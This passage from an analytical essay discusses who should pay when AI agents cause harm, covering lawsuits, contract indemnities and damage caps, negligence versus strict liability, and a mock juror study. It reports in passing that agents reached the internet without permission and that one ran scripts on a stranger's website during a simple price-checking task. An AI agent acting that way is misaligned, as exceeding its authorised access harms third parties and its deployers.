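California is already testing whether existing law covers harm done by AI agents. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Negligence covers only harm that a defendant could reasonably foresee. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the break-in, which should help the state's case.

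But the suit can't settle much about how developers and deployers should share a loss, because OpenAI was both. It also concerns a famous accident with an unusually well-documented cause, whereas a state government is much less likely to investigate a small shop's missing records.

Courts hearing chatbot cases have begun to clarify whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued a chatbot's developer. According to UIC Law Library, the court let the product liability claim proceed because it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The same reasoning could help someone injured by an agent's design, though the teenager was a user of the app and not a third party.

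### How contracts move the loss

A contract may let whoever pays the victim pass the loss on to someone else. This depends mostly on three kinds of clause. A usage policy lists what a customer may not do with the model. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses if a third party sues. A damage cap limits how much one side can recover from the other.

In its 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic promised to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringed someone's intellectual property. Customers promised to defend Anthropic against claims arising from use that broke its policies. Each side's liability to the other was generally limited to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, though the cap didn't apply to these indemnities. OpenAI's 2023 business terms had a similar cap, but customers also had to cover claims related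 to any application they built on its models.

These terms make the developer, which chose the training data, responsible for copyright claims, and the deployer responsible for many other claims. This makes sense when the deployer chose a dangerous use, but less sense when the deployer behaved well and its application did harm because of a flaw in the model.

The shop never agreed to these contracts, so a cap in them doesn't limit what it can recover. But a cap can greatly reduce the developer's reason to prevent accidents. In the running example, suppose the deployers have to pay the victims and each can recover up to a year's fees, say $20,000, from the developer. About twenty accidents a year would then cost the developer $400,000 instead of $10 million. Better training would cost it $2 million and save it $200,000. For the training to pay for itself, the cap would have to be at least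 $200,000 per accident.

Indemnities can have a similar effect when the law holds the developer liable. Suppose the developer must pay for every accident but can recover the full $500,000 from the deployer. Better training then saves the developer nothing directly. If each deployer has only $100,000, the developer bears $400,000 per accident, or $8 million a year. Halving the risk saves it $4 million a year, so it improves its training. An indemnity from a poor deployer therefore weakens the developer's incentive less than one from a rich deployer.

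Deployers that can tell how well a model is trained could refuse these terms or demand a lower price. If they can't tell, the contract may leave the loss with the party less able to prevent it.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void clauses that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. The text of the AI LEAD Act, published by the U.S. Congress, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations." Protecting small businesses from one-sided terms is a reasonable aim, but a broad ban could prevent useful bargains. For example, a developer should be able to recover its losses from a deployer that switched off the approval steps it had promised to use. A better rule would ban clauses that make customers pay for flaws in the model but allow clauses that make them pay for their own carelessness.

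### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, defends negligence liability, with qualifications. He wrote a 2024 report for RAND with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* found that developers may greatly increase their risk of liability if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices. When one company publishes a better way to test its agents, courts can start to expect other companies to use it. The report also found it considerably uncertain how courts would treat harm caused by people who misuse a model.

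This makes negligence better at spreading known precautions than Shavell's simple model suggests, but it is still a weak incentive to invent new ones. A developer that finds an expensive way to make agents safer might even hesitate to publish it, because failing to use it could then count as negligence.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate in September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reports. The two views are compatible because courts can apply existing law while legislators decide whether to make it stricter.

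### Should developers or users pay?

Herbosch also thinks existing law can handle harm by agents, and would generally hold the developer liable as the cheapest cost avoider. The law professor Catherine Sharkey similarly argued on the website Lawfare in 2024 that courts could adapt product liability law to AI. Both arguments are more convincing for flaws in the model than for accidents that depend on the access a customer gave the agent.

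Others would assign the loss to those who profit. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, points out that strict liability would move risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI. This is a good reason to compensate outsiders, but it doesn't show how the developer and the deployer should divide the loss, since both hope to profit.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the agents itself. One company would then both train and supervise the agents, as Waymo does with its cars, but buyers would have fewer independent businesses to choose from.

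Another possibility is to make users pay. The best argument for this is that users choose the task. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might restrict a useful tool for everyone because a few people abuse it. The argument is convincing for deliberate misuse. Someone who tells an agent to break into a competitor's website is almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider.

It is much less convincing for an accident like the shop's. The employee who asked for prices didn't know that the agent would run scripts on a stranger's site, and probably couldn't pay $500,000 anyway. Pearson (2026) argues for a "negligence shield" for end users because AI models are complex and unpredictable. A shield makes sense for ordinary users who can't foresee what an agent will do, but it shouldn't extend to businesses that decide how much access their agents have, since they control some of the cheapest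 precautions.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued for leaving more of these questions to contract. A hospital and a travel agency use the same model in different ways, and each knows more about its own risks than a legislator does. Each can negotiate its own price, limits and duties with the developer, whereas a single legal rule may suit neither.

Victims outside a contract can't bargain with companies they have never heard of, so contracts between companies can't replace a victim's legal claim. Once the law has given the victim a claim, a contract is a good way for companies to divide the loss, provided that both can pay and each can check what the other is doing.

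### How mock jurors reassigned the AI's blame

Even under a clear rule, a jury may have to decide how much each party was at fault. A mock juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, suggests that the victim may lose out when jurors do this.

The 199 American participants each judged two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They divided the fault twice, first with the AI system included and then without it.

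People put some blame on the AI system in about 37% to 40% of their judgments about the data loss and the leaked manuscript, compared with 10% to 16% for the other two accidents. The researchers had written the data loss and manuscript stories so that the deployer helped cause the harm. People therefore seem most likely to blame the AI system when there is also reason to blame the company that deployed it.

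One participant blamed the victim of the leak for 10% of the harm, the deployer for 40%, the user for 35% and the AI system for 15%. After learning that the AI system couldn't be at fault, the same person cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the loss were $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $75,000. If the deployer had taken on the AI system's share instead, the victim's share would have stayed at 10% and the victim would have received $90,000.

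Blame shifted to the victim or user in an estimated 27% to 73% of judgments, depending on how we expect jurors to reassign the AI system's share. If the deployer should take all of it, some went to the victim or user instead in 71 of 97 judgments. If the deployer, user and victim should keep the same proportions of blame as before, the victim or user got too much in 26 of 95. Of those 26, the victim alone got too much in 10, the user alone in 13 and both in 3.

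These numbers are small, and real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other before deciding. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without the explanation about the AI system, and some people might have changed their answers anyway. It left out the developer, so it can't show whether jurors would shift blame to the developer if they could.

In the last stage, participants learned how fault affects payment and then divided the fault again. Some learned about rules with sharp thresholds, such as contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault receives nothing. Participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. Those who did gave other reasons, such as a new argument about the facts, and didn't mention the money.

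Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover everything they are owed from any company or person that carelessly deployed or used the AI system. If jurors moved blame from a rich deployer to a user with no savings, the victim could still collect from the deployer. But victims would still recover less if jurors blamed them for the harm.

Treating an agent like an employee would deal with both problems. Employers are liable for their employees' share of the fault. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two together, which took the employer past the 60% threshold for paying the victim in full. A deployer would likewise be automatically liable for whatever share the jurors gave its agent. It would still need a claim against the developer when poor training caused the harm, because a deployer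 can't correct the training itself.
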